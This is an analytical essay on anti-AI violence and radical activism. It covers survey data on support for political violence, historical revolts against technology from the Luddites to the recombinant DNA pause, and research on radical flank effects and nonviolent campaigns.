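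Lubrano sees two strategies behind these incidents. Attacks on people follow what anarchists call "propaganda of the deed", in which one person's violence is supposed to inspire others. Moreno-Gama allegedly wrote that he "must lead by example" if he was going to urge others to kill. Attacks on infrastructure are meant to weaken the technological system directly. These attacks seldom cause casualties, but a power cut in January can endanger people who depend on electric heating or medical equipment.

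He describes small cells and lone individuals who have converged on similar targets, and he doesn't think anyone coordinated them. He concludes that the violence is escalating, which may be right, especially for attacks on people's homes. But he also says that nobody has a comprehensive database of anti-technology attacks, and that existing databases list many of them as "left-wing" or "environmentalist". Without a consistent count from earlier years, it's hard to tell a real increase from closer attention.

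The count also depends on which attacks qualify. Lubrano includes the sabotage of high-speed railway lines during the 2026 Milan-Cortina Winter Olympics, for which the saboteurs cited policing and control of the masses as motives. Others might classify that as an attack on the police or the Olympics. The Vulkangruppe has carried out at least 13 attacks since 2011, so it was attacking technology long before ChatGPT was released, though AI may have given it a new reason to do so.

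### How a fear becomes a terrorist cause

*Will AI Concerns Become a New Source of Terrorism?* (McCabe, 2026) examines the danger using the record of anti-AI violence so far and the history of how new terrorist causes emerge. The best-known work on that history is probably "The Causes of Terrorism" (1981) by the political scientist Martha Crenshaw. She separated preconditions, which make terrorism possible over the long run, from precipitants, the events that set it off. The preconditions include a real grievance and a lack of lawful ways to pursue it. She also observed that terrorism tends to appear where an educated minority is deeply dissatisfied and the general public is passive, because the minority can't start a mass movement and looks for a shortcut.

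Part of this fits the people worried about AI uncomfortably well. A small, highly educated group thinks AI may kill everyone. Much of the public also worries about AI, but few voters treat it as a priority.

The lack of lawful options fits much less well. Members of Congress have proposed a ban on superintelligence, courts have heard the activists' arguments, and several heads of AI companies now say publicly that AI development should slow down. Someone who claims in 2026 that nobody will listen is mistaken, though he might reasonably say that nobody has acted. But his perception may matter more than the facts, because people act on the options they believe they have.

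Most grievances never produce a terrorist campaign, even when these preconditions are present. Researchers who study only the causes that turned violent will find grievances and a lack of political access everywhere, and may overestimate how dangerous the combination is. They would need to study angry minorities that stayed peaceful just as closely.

### How many people support political violence?

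Surveys give very different answers. *Views on democracy and political violence in the United States in 2025* (Wintemute, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent American one, which questioned 8,248 adults in May and June 2025. The researchers defined violence as physical force strong enough to cause pain or injury, and asked whether violence was justified to advance each of 20 political aims, none of which concerned AI.

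| Question | Share of adults |
|---|---|
| Violence is usually or always justified for at least one of the 20 aims | 35.6% |
| Violence is usually or always justified "in general" for an important aim | 2.5% |
| Very or completely willing to damage property | 2.7% |
| Very or completely willing to injure a person | 1.8% |
| Very or completely willing to kill a person | 1.8% |

The 35.6% is high because it counts anyone who chose at least one of the aims. The most common choice, stopping illegal immigration, got 14.3%. Protecting animal rights got 11.9%, and protecting the environment or stopping climate change got 8.9%. Some people may also have had lawful force in mind. Someone who thinks force is justified "to reinforce the police" could simply approve of police making arrests.

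Even the figure for killing is hard to take literally. There are about 260 million adults in the United States, so 1.8% would be 4.7 million people very willing to kill for a political goal. If many of them meant it and had the chance, there would be far more political murders.

Careless answers could account for a good part of it. People could choose "not", "somewhat", "very" or "completely" willing, and the researchers combined the last two. If 2% of respondents answered at random, half of them would choose "very" or "completely", which alone would produce a figure of 1%. The political scientist Sean Westwood and colleagues made this criticism of earlier surveys in "Current Research Overstates American Support for Political Violence" (2022). They also found that people are much less tolerant of a specific violent crime than of violence in the abstract.

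Polarization Research Lab, which produced that work, puts support far lower. Its *Americans reject political violence, but see it as an imminent threat* (2025) reports that fewer than 1% of Americans endorse acts such as partisan murder. Most people still see political violence as a major threat, and many say less about politics because they are afraid. Robert Pape, who directs the Chicago Project on Security and Threats, told PolitiFact that tens of millions of Americans support political violence. Both findings can accurately reflect what people said, because "violence" covers everything from a shove at a protest to an assassination.

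Three polls from late 2025 found that between 79% and 91% of Americans oppose political violence, according to PolitiFact's *Are Democrats growing more accepting of political violence?* Some of that opposition had become less firm. In December 2022, 57% of people completely disagreed that "true American patriots may have to resort to violence" to save the country. Three years later 41% did, though most of those who changed their answer moved only to "mostly disagree". In Wintemute and colleagues' panel, strong agreement with the same statement fell from 8.1% in 2024 to 5.9% in 2025. Experts warned PolitiFact that recent news can change how people answer.

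Support then seems to have fallen. *Political Violence*, an overview by the UC Davis Centers for Violence Prevention, where Wintemute works, lists a preprint reporting less support in mid-2026 than before. *Support for political violence drops across the board* (Dolan, 2026) likewise describes a survey in which willingness to harm people dropped across the political spectrum before the midterm elections. The shots at Gibson's house and the firebomb at Altman's came in the same year. A national average is a very poor guide to what a handful of people will do, because one person can commit an attack even as millions of others become more peaceful.

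### Fear of technology and support for violence

GNET quotes a 2026 study in the journal *Terrorism and Political Violence* that found a "robust association between technological fear and support for political violence" among American adults.

Fear of AI and support for violence could be linked because something else produces both, rather than because fear makes people violent. For example, the UC Davis Centers for Violence Prevention reports that people who use social media are more likely to support political violence. They may also see more frightening posts about AI. Suppose half of all adults use social media heavily, and that 60% of those heavy users fear technology and 10% support violence. Among everyone else, 30% fear technology and 2% support violence. Suppose also that within each half, fearful people are no more likely to support violence than anyone else. A survey of all adults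 would still find support for violence among 7.3% of fearful people and 4.9% of the others, even though fear has no effect in this example.

Researchers can adjust only for factors they have measured, such as social media use, age and politics. Causation might also run the other way, if people who already want to fight the system come to fear AI as part of it. An experiment could separate these possibilities by randomly giving people alarming or neutral articles about AI and then asking their views on violence. Even a clear result would apply to the opinion pyramid and do little to explain who throws a firebomb.

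Another UC Davis study followed the same people from 2022 to 2023. Support for political violence fell for 19.9% of them, rose for 14.2% and stayed the same for the rest. Support tended to fall among people whose finances had improved and to rise among people who said they had given up on politics. This is also a correlation, but it fits the idea that violence becomes more attractive when lawful politics looks useless. It also gives people who campaign on AI a reason to worry about fatalism, which usually leads to inaction but might occasionally lead to violence.

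### Why nobody can pick out the attackers in advance

Suppose somebody invents a test that flags 99% of people who will attack someone over AI and clears 99% of people who won't. The government gives it to all 260 million American adults, 10 of whom will carry out such an attack.

The test catches all 10 attackers, or perhaps misses one. It also wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, about 2.6 million people. A flagged person therefore has about a one in 260,000 chance of being an attacker. Investigating 2.6 million people would take far more officers than any police force has, and it would give many of them a new and legitimate grievance.

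No real test is close to 99% accurate. Fear of AI would be a very poor test, since most Americans report some. Even screening for the belief that AI will probably cause extinction would flag tens of millions of people.

The same test works much better on people who have made a threat than on people who hold an opinion, because attackers are more common in that smaller group. Suppose 1,000 people have threatened a particular executive and five of them mean it. The test would flag those five and about 10 of the others, so roughly one in three of the people it flags would be a real attacker. Investigators could look into all 15 properly.

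Research on earlier attackers gives this approach some support. Paul Gill, John Horgan and Paige Deckert studied 119 lone-actor terrorists in "Bombing Alone" (2014). About 64% had told family or friends that they intended to do something, so friends have good reason to take such remarks seriously. But many people have said online that they would like to see a billionaire dead. The study can't show how many people make similar remarks and never act, because it included only people who had carried out or planned terrorism.

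### Who is to blame?

After the attack on Altman's home, commentators argued over who had encouraged it. Weiss-Blatt blames apocalyptic rhetoric, and she can point out that the 20-year-old suspect allegedly wrote about extinction in much the same terms as the activists. If the allegations are true, his fear came at least partly from other people.

But one case can't show how often such rhetoric has this effect. In the voter survey Jain reported, 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, and almost none of those people have attacked anyone. The effect could still be real but far too small for a survey to detect. Suppose 50 million people hear that AI will kill everyone, and this raises each person's chance of committing an attack from one in 50 million to one in 25 million. The expected number of attackers would rise from one to two.

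Nathan Kalmoe's experiments offer some indirect support for Weiss-Blatt. In "Fueling the Fire" (2014), he had Americans read political messages with or without mildly violent metaphors, such as "fight". The metaphors increased support for political violence among people with aggressive personalities, especially young adults, but not among people in general. But telling people that a technology is deadly isn't the same as using violent metaphors, and Kalmoe measured opinions rather than actions.

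Blaming the activists also ignores that a frightened young man could have learned the idea of extinction from the AI companies themselves. In May 2023 Altman and Amodei signed a public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. If the warnings are accurate, people need to hear them. It is reasonable to ask speakers not to overstate their certainty and to reject violence clearly, but it would be too much to ask them to keep quiet about a danger they believe in because one listener in many millions might become violent.

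Lubrano worries more about governments treating lawful critics, even those who want to dismantle the whole technological system, like people who set fires. He argues that this would confirm the extremists' story about surveillance and oppression and may push more people towards violence. His argument is plausible and fits the base-rate problem, since almost none of the critics treated this way would be dangerous. However, his evidence is mainly case histories, and he doesn't measure how many people such treatment has radicalized.

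Veilleux-Lepage holds the industry partly responsible. He thinks grievances become dangerous when people see a tangible harm and no legitimate way to stop it, and executives who call AI inevitable tell the public that no such way exists. He argues from historical analogies, and the UC Davis finding about people who gave up on politics mildly supports his view. But talk of inevitability could also discourage violence. Someone who believes that AI will arrive whatever anybody does would expect attacking a chief executive to be as useless as signing a petition. The danger may come mainly from people who think that politics is hopeless but that one dramatic act could still work.

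All three explanations could apply to the same man. He might hear from activists that everyone will die and from executives that nothing can stop it, then find that officials regard him as a suspect for saying so. To find out how much each contributed, researchers would need to know what attackers had read and heard, and compare them with people of the same age who had read and heard the same things but had not become violent. Court records might eventually show what Moreno-Gama had read and heard.

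## Earlier revolts against new technology

People attacked machines long before AI existed. In 1675 silk weavers in Spitalfields, a poor part of London, spent four days breaking and burning looms that let one man do the work of nearly twenty, as Griffin recounts in *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots*. How much we can learn about AI from such revolts depends on whom the technology harmed, whether those people had legal ways to seek redress, what they attacked, how the state responded and what changed.

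### The Luddites

The Luddites were skilled textile workers in the Midlands and North of England who destroyed machinery between 1811 and 1816 in the name of a mythical leader, Ned Ludd. The movement began among Nottinghamshire framework knitters, who made their living on machines, though people now call anyone who dislikes new technology a Luddite. *Writings of the Luddites* (Binfield, 2004) describes the knitters' complaints that some employers used wide frames to make cheap material, which they cut up and sewed into shoddy stockings. Some also hired "colts", workers who hadn't served the seven-year apprenticeship the law required. Both practices pushed down wages at a time when war had closed export markets and food was expensive.

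The knitters claimed in *The declaration of the framework knitters*, dated 1 January 1812, that a royal charter empowered them to destroy frames that made goods "in a fraudulent and deceitful manner". The machines themselves were more of a threat in Yorkshire, where croppers trimmed woollen cloth with shears weighing 40 or 50 pounds. The new shearing frame let less skilled people do the job, though not as well.

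The historian Eric Hobsbawm called much machine-breaking "collective bargaining by riot". Most knitters worked in scattered villages on frames they rented from their employers. Strikes were hard to enforce because a hungry neighbour could carry on working, so knitters broke the frames to make work impossible. *The machine breakers* (Hobsbawm, 1952) quotes a Nottingham official who observed in 1814 that knitters who owned their frames could simply stop work, while those who rented them had found it most effective to smash them. Miners in Northumberland, who presumably had nothing against the machinery itself, burned pit-head machinery in the 1740s and won a sizeable pay rise.

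Hobsbawm wanted to defend early workers' movements against the charge of blind rage, but his word "bargaining" understates some of the Luddites' violence. The National Archives' *The proclamation of Ned Ludd* reproduces a notice from December 1811 that threatens informers with death. The following April, Yorkshire Luddites murdered William Horsfall, a mill owner.

Workers had few lawful means of redress. Few could vote, and the *Combination Act of 1800* limited their right to organize. Over several decades, Parliament had repealed many of the laws that protected wages and apprenticeships, despite repeated appeals from workers, according to Macmillan's *The English Luddites and Machine Breaking*. Public negotiations with the Nottingham employers failed in December 1811. The knitters then lobbied for more than five months for a bill to regulate their trade, but the House of Lords rejected it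 in one afternoon (Luddite Bicentenary's *The Framework-knitters Bill is rejected by the House of Lords*, 2012).

The government sent 12,000 troops, more than Wellington had taken to fight Napoleon's army in the Peninsula in 1808. Parliament's *Frame Breaking Act* of March 1812 made it a capital crime to destroy machinery in the stocking and lace trades. In the debate recorded in Hansard's *Frame Work Bill*, opponents asked for an inquiry into the workers' distress first. One warned that the death penalty would make witnesses even less willing to testify and give offenders a new reason to kill them. The minister responsible recommended the bill "not in the certainty, but in the hope" that it would work.

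It's doubtful that the Act's death penalty ended the Luddite movement. In January 1813 the authorities hanged 17 men at York, three of them for Horsfall's murder, but the Act didn't cover Yorkshire's shearing frames, so the court must have relied on other laws. Parliament replaced the death penalty with transportation to a penal colony later in 1813, then restored it in 1817. Binfield attributes the end of the movement to soldiers and spies, but also to the reopening of foreign trade, cheaper food and some concessions on wages and the use of machinery. Nobody can say how much machine-breaking helped the knitters win those concessions.

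### The Swing riots

The farm labourers who rioted in 1830 had a simpler grievance, the threshing machine. Threshing, or beating grain out of its husks, had earned them up to half of their winter income. A horse-powered machine made each worker about five times as productive, so farmers needed far fewer workers.

In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) tested whether threshing machines caused the unrest. They used newspaper advertisements and farming surveys to locate the machines, and compared 9,674 parishes. Riots occurred in 13.6% of parishes with no recorded machine and in 26.1% of parishes with one.

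That difference doesn't prove that the machines caused the riots. Farmers may have avoided buying them where they expected trouble, for example, which would hide part of the effect. Caprettini and Voth therefore used soil type to test the link. Only wheat was worth threshing by machine, and British farmers grew less of it on heavy clay. Parishes with more clay had fewer machines and, in 1830–32, fewer riots. Before 1830, clay had made no clear difference to unrest. Since clay is unlikely to reduce unrest directly, this is good evidence that the machines caused riots.

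The size of the effect is much less certain. This method gives an estimate of about 6.4 more riots for each extra recorded machine, with a plausible range of roughly 3 to 10. But the average parish had 0.062 recorded machines, so an effect of 6.4 would imply 0.40 riots per parish from machines alone, more than the 0.31 that took place. The true figure is probably near the bottom of the range. Even that would overstate the effect of one machine, because most machines went unrecorded. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, and only 36 of those had advertisements that mentioned one.

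The link between machines and riots was only about a third as strong in the half of parishes nearest to manufacturing towns, where labourers could more easily find other work. It was stronger where landowners had enclosed more of the common land on which poor families used to keep animals. Caprettini and Voth call these results suggestive because they couldn't use the soil method for them.

The labourers had no vote, though they could petition Parliament. Courts sentenced 252 people to death, and the government executed 19 and transported hundreds more to Australia. Hobsbawm thought this revolt was perhaps the most effective episode of machine-breaking. The labourers soon lost their wage gains, but threshing machines didn't return on anything like the old scale. He couldn't say how much of this success was due to the rioters, because some farmers also disliked the machines and had left them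 out for the crowd to destroy. Caprettini and Voth reported in an earlier working paper, *Rage Against the Machines*, that patenting and the adoption of new technology slowed for decades in the riot areas, but they left this out of the conclusions of their published paper, which has the same title.

### Kaczynski's argument

Theodore Kaczynski hadn't lost his job to a machine. He had taught mathematics at Berkeley, resigned in 1969 and moved to a cabin in Montana, from which he carried out bombings between 1978 and 1995. He got his 35,000-word manifesto, "Industrial Society and Its Future", into The Washington Post by threatening to go on killing. The argument goes roughly like this:

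1. People need goals that take effort, and they need to reach a reasonable number of them. Kaczynski called this the "power process".
2. Industry has made survival too easy to satisfy that need. People turn to "surrogate activities" such as sport, research or activism, which don't satisfy it either.
3. A complex society also has to suppress natural impulses, including anger and violence, and this makes people feel powerless.
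4. Nobody can reform such a society, because technology is a single system. Modern medicine, for instance, depends on the chemical and electronics industries, so people can't keep the medicine and give up the rest.
5. People must therefore destroy the whole system, and soon, because the bigger it gets, the more suffering its collapse will cause.

He supported the fourth step with the example of the car. At first nobody had to own one, and those who did could travel further. Then towns spread out until many people couldn't get to work without one. He argued that people accept each new technology because it looks beneficial on its own, but that together the technologies leave them less free.

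According to UnHerd, the political theorist Sean Fleming traces Kaczynski's ideas to three academics: the French philosopher Jacques Ellul, the British zoologist Desmond Morris and the American psychologist Martin Seligman. Environmentalists contributed very little. In *Searching for Ecoterrorism* (2024), Fleming went through the papers from Kaczynski's cabin and concluded that he cared about "wild nature" mainly as a place where people could live without supervision. Kaczynski poached, threw cans in the woods and preferred abandoned wasteland to national parks.

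The observation about cars is a good one, and many nonviolent people have made it, but it doesn't mean that reform is impossible. Governments took the lead out of petrol without abolishing cars, and phased out the gases that were destroying the ozone layer without abolishing refrigerators. These reforms didn't address the loss of freedom that bothered Kaczynski most, but they show that people can remove part of a technology and keep the rest.

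Kaczynski's remedy is much worse than the problem. Before industry, nearly half of all children died before adulthood, and the land couldn't feed eight billion people without machines and artificial fertilizer. Moen argues in *The Unabomber's Ethics* that Kaczynski could justify his programme only by assuming that any bombed-out world, after any amount of suffering, is better than any future technological civilization.

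Kaczynski's later book *Anti-Tech Revolution* (2016) also undermines his plan. In it he argued that competition favours groups that grab power in the short term, regardless of the later consequences. If so, the first group to rebuild its machines after a collapse would dominate the others, and the system would start again. And if nobody controls the system, as he believed, killing the owner of a computer shop couldn't weaken it. In 1971 he wrote in his journal that his motive was "simply personal revenge" and that he didn't expect to accomplish anything. Fleming points out that this motive was still political, because Kaczynski wanted revenge on the scientists and bureaucrats he blamed for destroying freedom.

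### From Kaczynski to eco-extremism

A Mexican group, Individualists Tending Toward the Wild (ITS), took up his methods in 2011 and sent bombs to nanotechnology researchers. Lubrano attributes the killing of a scientist that year to ITS and says the group claimed 48 attacks before its activity declined. The group's claims are unreliable, and HSToday's *Eco-Radicalism, Insurrectionary Anarchism, and Eco-Fascism* notes that it has falsely taken credit for several murders in the United States.

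Kaczynski repudiated ITS in 2012. He wanted a revolution that would free people, whereas the group's members came to despise people in general and admitted they had no hope of winning. No government could have ended their campaign with a concession, because they wanted nothing that anyone could give them.

### The Earth Liberation Front

Members of the Earth Liberation Front (ELF), a loose network of radical environmentalists, burned buildings and vehicles but had a rule against harming people. In 1998 they caused $12 million of damage at a ski resort in Vail, Colorado, which was expanding into lynx habitat. In 2001 they burned down a research centre at the University of Washington because they believed, apparently wrongly, that a scientist there was genetically engineering poplar trees. HSToday counts more than 189 arson and vandalism attacks by the ELF and its sister group, the Animal Liberation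 Front, over three decades, and no deaths.

The disagreement over whether to call this terrorism is partly about words. American law enforcement agencies often count political violence against property as terrorism, while many scholars prefer "ecotage". Fleming cites a study of 11,562 illegal incidents linked to the environmental and animal rights movements between 1973 and 2010. Only four of them killed anyone, and Kaczynski was responsible for three of those. Arson can kill a night guard or a firefighter even when the arsonist doesn't intend it, so luck as well as care may explain the ELF's record.

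Members of the Earth Liberation Front had lawful options, including courts, elections and a large environmental movement, but thought them too slow. The FBI broke up the main American cell through Operation Backfire. A former member recorded his friends with a hidden microphone, most of the others then agreed to cooperate, and judges sent some of them to prison for more than ten years. The network had no central leadership to arrest, but each cell depended on a few people keeping a secret for life. The ski resort at Vail, which members had set on fire, rebuilt and opened its new runs.

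### Nuclear power and nuclear arms

Opponents of nuclear power, who feared accidents and radioactive waste, had better access to lawful politics than the Luddites and used it. In 1975 thousands of farmers, winegrowers and students occupied the site of a planned reactor at Wyhl in West Germany while others fought it in court, and the state government eventually abandoned the plant. Austrians voted in 1978, by 50.5% to 49.5%, not to switch on a reactor that was already finished. At Seabrook, New Hampshire, police arrested more than 1,400 peaceful occupiers in 1977. The plant opened in 1990 with only one of its two planned reactors.

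The anti-nuclear movement was only partly responsible for the decline in nuclear construction. Building costs also rose steeply, and the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986 frightened people who had never been to a protest. Some opponents used violence. In Spain, the Basque separatist group ETA killed several people, including the chief engineer of the Lemóniz nuclear plant, in a campaign against the plant, and the government later abandoned the project.

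A movement that succeeds can also do harm. Germany closed its last three nuclear reactors in 2023, while it was still burning coal. The economist Stephen Jarvis and colleagues estimated in 2019 that the first years of the phase-out had led to more than 1,100 extra deaths a year, mostly from coal plants' air pollution.

Campaigners against nuclear arms wanted to prevent a catastrophe that hadn't happened, but they could point to Hiroshima and to harm already under way. Scientists and volunteers in St Louis collected children's milk teeth and found that radioactive strontium from weapons tests was building up in them. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They kept testing underground, and France and China didn't sign the treaty. In June 1982 about a million people gathered in New York to demand a freeze on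 nuclear weapons. The world's stock of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in 1986 to about 12,000.

How much of this the protesters caused is disputed, because the Cuban missile crisis and Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms also pushed governments towards agreement. The protesters didn't get nuclear weapons abolished, and nine countries now have them. Most governments responded to peaceful protesters with arrests and surveillance, but in 1985 French agents sank the Greenpeace ship Rainbow Warrior in New Zealand, killing a photographer.

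### The pause on recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and grow it in bacteria. Some worried they might accidentally create a new disease. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or inserting DNA from animal viruses. As far as anyone knows, they complied.

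About 150 people met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 and replaced the pause on some genetic engineering experiments with precautions that increased with the risk. Riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside them. The US National Institutes of Health, which funded much of the research, issued binding rules for its grant-holders in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years as the dangers seemed smaller. By 1982 patients could buy human insulin made by bacteria.

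The pause lasted about eight months and covered only some experiments. The scientists at Asilomar did not take up biological weapons or the ethics of altering human beings, and the secret Soviet weapons programme later used the same techniques. The scientists also left the public out of most of the discussion. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, imposed its own moratorium on the riskier work at Harvard and MIT until a panel of residents had studied it. The panel, which included a nurse and a nun, allowed the research with extra safeguards.

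### The comparison

| Movement | Who was at risk | Lawful redress | What people attacked | State's response | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luddites | Skilled textile workers | Narrow and unsuccessful | Frames and mills, sometimes people | Troops, hangings, transportation | Some concessions; machines stayed |
| Swing rioters | Farm labourers | Petitions, but no vote | Threshing machines and barns | Troops, 19 executions, transportation | Far fewer threshing machines for a time |
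| Kaczynski and ITS | Everyone, in Kaczynski's view; wild nature, in ITS's | Open to Kaczynski, who rejected it; of no interest to ITS | Scientists and executives | Life in prison for Kaczynski | No limits on technology |
| Earth Liberation Front | Animals and wild places | Open but slow | Buildings and vehicles | Informants and long sentences | No lasting limits |
| Opponents of nuclear power | People near reactors | Courts and votes | Mostly nothing; they occupied sites | Arrests, then some concessions | Cancelled plants and some phase-outs |
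| Opponents of nuclear arms | Everyone | Open in democracies | Mostly nothing; they marched and blockaded | Arrests, surveillance and treaties | Test ban and fewer warheads, but no abolition |
| DNA researchers | Possibly everyone | They could act themselves | Nothing | Official guidelines | Safer laboratories; research resumed |

Successful movements mostly asked for something specific that someone had the power to grant, such as a higher wage, a cancelled reactor or a treaty banning open-air nuclear tests. Having such a demand seems to have mattered at least as much as how angry people were.

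### How well the comparison fits AI

A threshing machine could put many of the men in a village out of work in the same winter, and they all knew each other, whereas AI may take work from people who will never meet, such as a translator in Leeds and an illustrator in Lyon. Caprettini and Voth say unrest over technological unemployment has been rare, but they warn that quick job losses concentrated in one region can lead to violence. If the losses are scattered, both riots and an effective union look less likely. Data centres are an exception, because the people who object to the noise or the electricity bills live near each other and have a specific building to oppose. Their campaigns look more like the protests against the planned nuclear plant at Wyhl than like Luddism.

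The supply of AI is also far more concentrated than the supply of stocking frames was. A handful of companies train the leading models, and one Taiwanese firm, TSMC, makes most of the advanced chips. That makes AI, like nuclear power, easier to regulate than a machine any village carpenter could copy. It doesn't make sabotage more useful, because a company can keep copies of a model in several countries, whereas smashing a frame stopped its production.

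The DNA pause had an advantage that a pause on AI would lack. In 1974 hardly anyone was making money from recombinant DNA, and a scientist who ignored the rules risked losing public grants. AI companies have private investors and large revenues, and each fears that its rivals won't stop. A conference of researchers probably couldn't restrain them without a law.

AI also spreads faster than these earlier technologies did. Andrew Meikle invented his threshing machine in 1786, and farm labourers revolted against such machines 44 years later. A nuclear reactor takes years to build, so its opponents have time to challenge it in court, whereas a company can release a new AI model to millions of people overnight. Regulators have more time if they concentrate on data centres, which are large, slow to build and hard to hide.

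People who fear extinction from AI differ most from the Luddites, because no payment would satisfy someone who thinks the technology will kill everyone. An employer could placate a Luddite with a better wage, and a government could do something similar for a translator by paying for retraining or taxing AI companies. The campaigns over nuclear war and DNA research are much closer precedents for the fear of extinction, and they suggest inspection, treaties and safety rules as remedies. However, anti-nuclear campaigners could show people photographs of Hiroshima, and people who warn of extinction from AI have no comparable past disaster to show.

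The feared DNA accidents never happened either. Someone who wants to pause AI can say that the precautions worked, and an accelerationist can say that they were unnecessary. The DNA pause shows that scientists can restrain themselves, but it doesn't show whether they needed to.

### The revolts nobody remembers

These cases aren't a fair sample, because people remember dramatic movements. Hobsbawm noted that resistance to machines was surprisingly weak overall, and that printers caused little trouble when steam-age presses arrived after 1815. Griffin adds that threats and grumbling seldom reached the archives. Threshing machines had worked in many places for decades without any recorded collective protest.

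Selection can also distort the comparison between peaceful and violent methods. Suppose that five of 50 peaceful campaigns against a technology succeeded, as did one of 10 violent campaigns. Both methods worked 10% of the time. But if historians remember every violent campaign and only the successful peaceful ones, peaceful protest will seem to have worked every time. The anti-nuclear campaigns and the DNA pause are famous partly because they achieved something. To learn which methods work, researchers would have to list the technologies that people had reason to resist, then look for every campaign against them, including forgotten petitions to Parliament.

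## What radical action and the response to it do to a cause

When Stop AI members chained OpenAI's door shut, they may have changed how people saw PauseAI, which had no part in the blockade. Social scientists call this the radical flank effect, in which a movement's radicals raise or lower support for its moderates. PauseAI might look reasonable by contrast, and reporters covering the blockade might ask its organizers for comment. Or people might lump the two groups together and dislike both.

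In his 1963 letter from Birmingham jail, Martin Luther King Jr. deliberately contrasted his movement with a more radical one. He warned that if white Americans dismissed nonviolent leaders like him, millions of Black people would turn to Black nationalism. The warning made sense only because his readers could tell the two movements apart and had something to offer the nonviolent one.

### Donations and votes in the civil rights era

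The sociologist Herbert Haines studied the outside income of seven civil rights organizations to see how radicals affected donations ("Black Radicalization and the Funding of Civil Rights: 1957–1970", 1984). The total rose steeply during the 1960s, as some activists took up Black Power and riots broke out in many cities. Much of the new money went to moderates such as the National Urban League, while the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee lost many of its donors after it turned to Black Power in 1966. Haines concluded that the radicals had made donors more willing to fund moderate groups.

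That is plausible, but the moderates were also winning court cases and new laws in those years, which attracts donors too. No one can know how much they would have raised without the radicals.

Radical action can help a movement's moderates raise more money while turning the public towards politicians who promise order. In "Agenda Seeding" (2020), the political scientist Omar Wasow studied Black-led protests from 1960 to 1972. Democrats gained about 1.6 to 2.5 percentage points in presidential elections in counties near nonviolent protests. To estimate the effect of violent protests, he used rainfall in April 1968, after King's murder, because rain keeps people off the streets but has nothing to do with their politics. Violent protests appear to have moved white voters towards the Republicans by 1.5 to 7.9 points, possibly enough to decide that year's election.

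### Contrast and association in experiments

Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg ran two online experiments with 2,772 people, one on animal rights and one on climate change ("Radical Flanks of Social Movements Can Increase Support for Moderate Factions", 2022). Everyone read the same description of a moderate group, but the description of a second group in the same movement varied. The second group had either mild or radical aims, and used either ordinary tactics or radical ones, such as destroying property.

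People supported the moderate group more when the other group used radical tactics, because they then saw the moderates as less radical and identified with them more. Radical aims alone didn't have this effect. These results suggest that Stop AI's blockades could help PauseAI, but that Stop AI's plan to outlaw most machine learning would not.

Willer and Feinberg had earlier reported an apparently opposite result in *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Popular Support for Social Movements*. In three experiments, on animal rights, Black Lives Matter and protests against Trump, people who read about protesters blocking traffic, damaging property or using inflammatory language identified less with the movement and supported its cause less.

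Both results can be true because one measures support for a group and the other measures support for its cause. Suppose 40 people in a hundred support a pause on AI development, and 20 of those like PauseAI. After a blockade, five of the supporters who didn't like PauseAI stop supporting a pause, and eight others come to like the group. Support for PauseAI has risen from 20 to 28, so an organizer who polls only on her own group will think the blockade worked, even though support for a pause has fallen from 40 to 35.

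The effect also varies between studies. Dasch and colleagues (2024) found in one study that a radical flank raised support for moderates, but in another its clearest effect was to lower support for the radicals. Kane (2025), in *Replication of The Radical Flank*, set out to repeat that work and calls the existing evidence mixed.

### Just Stop Oil on the motorway

In November 2022, members of the British climate group Just Stop Oil stopped traffic on the M25, London's orbital motorway, by climbing gantries over the road on several days. Markus Ostarek and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,415 people before and after the protest. Support for Friends of the Earth, a much older and milder group, rose from about 50% to about 53%. People who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to identify more with Friends of the Earth, which suggests that the protest contributed to the rise. The researchers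 found no comparable rise in support for climate policies.

This is better evidence than an online experiment in one way, because the protest was real and people learned about it from ordinary news. But everyone in Britain could have heard about it, so there was no unexposed group for comparison. The United Nations climate summit also took place that month and may have improved some people's opinion of environmentalists.

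The same motorway campaign led to some of the longest sentences for peaceful protest in modern Britain. In 2024 a judge sent five people to prison for four or five years for planning it, and the Court of Appeal shortened the sentences the next year. Just Stop Oil announced in March 2025 that it would end its direct action. It said it had won because the new government had promised to issue no new oil and gas licences, though the prison terms probably did not help recruitment.

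*Strength in Weakness*, a conference paper on groups as different as Hamas and New York Radical Women, argues that radicals help a movement when they are weak. A weak radical flank makes the centre look moderate, while a strong one damages the movement's credibility and makes it hard for the centre to deny any connection. Stop AI is small, but in this theory a flank's strength depends on what it can do, and one person with a firebomb can get more attention than a large peaceful protest.

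### Nonviolent campaigns and the 3.5% rule

In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006 that tried to bring down a government, drive out an occupier or win independence. About 53% of the mainly nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones. They attributed the difference mainly to the larger size of nonviolent campaigns. Parents, pensioners and people with jobs can join a march or a strike far more easily than a guerrilla army, and soldiers are less willing to shoot at a crowd that may include their relatives.

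Chenoweth later noticed that no campaign in the data had failed when at least 3.5% of the population took part at its peak. This became the "3.5% rule", and Stop AI took its target of 12 million Americans from it. In a 2020 update, Chenoweth named two exceptions, Brunei in 1962 and Bahrain in 2011, and warned against treating the figure as a guarantee.

One good reason for the warning is that very few campaigns have been that big, and a short run of successes can be luck. Even if campaigns of that size succeeded only 80% of the time, ten in a row would all succeed about one time in nine. People also join campaigns because they are already winning, so a huge crowd may be a result of success as much as a cause.

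Critics also object to the broader comparison because nonviolent movements may form more often where the government is already weak, which would make nonviolence look more effective than it is. Mohammad Ali Kadivar and Neil Ketchley pointed out in 2018 that people in many campaigns classed as nonviolent threw stones or burned police stations, and that such unarmed violence often accompanied political liberalization. Success has also become rarer. By Chenoweth's count, fewer than 34% of nonviolent revolutions since 2010 have succeeded, compared with about 8% of violent ones.

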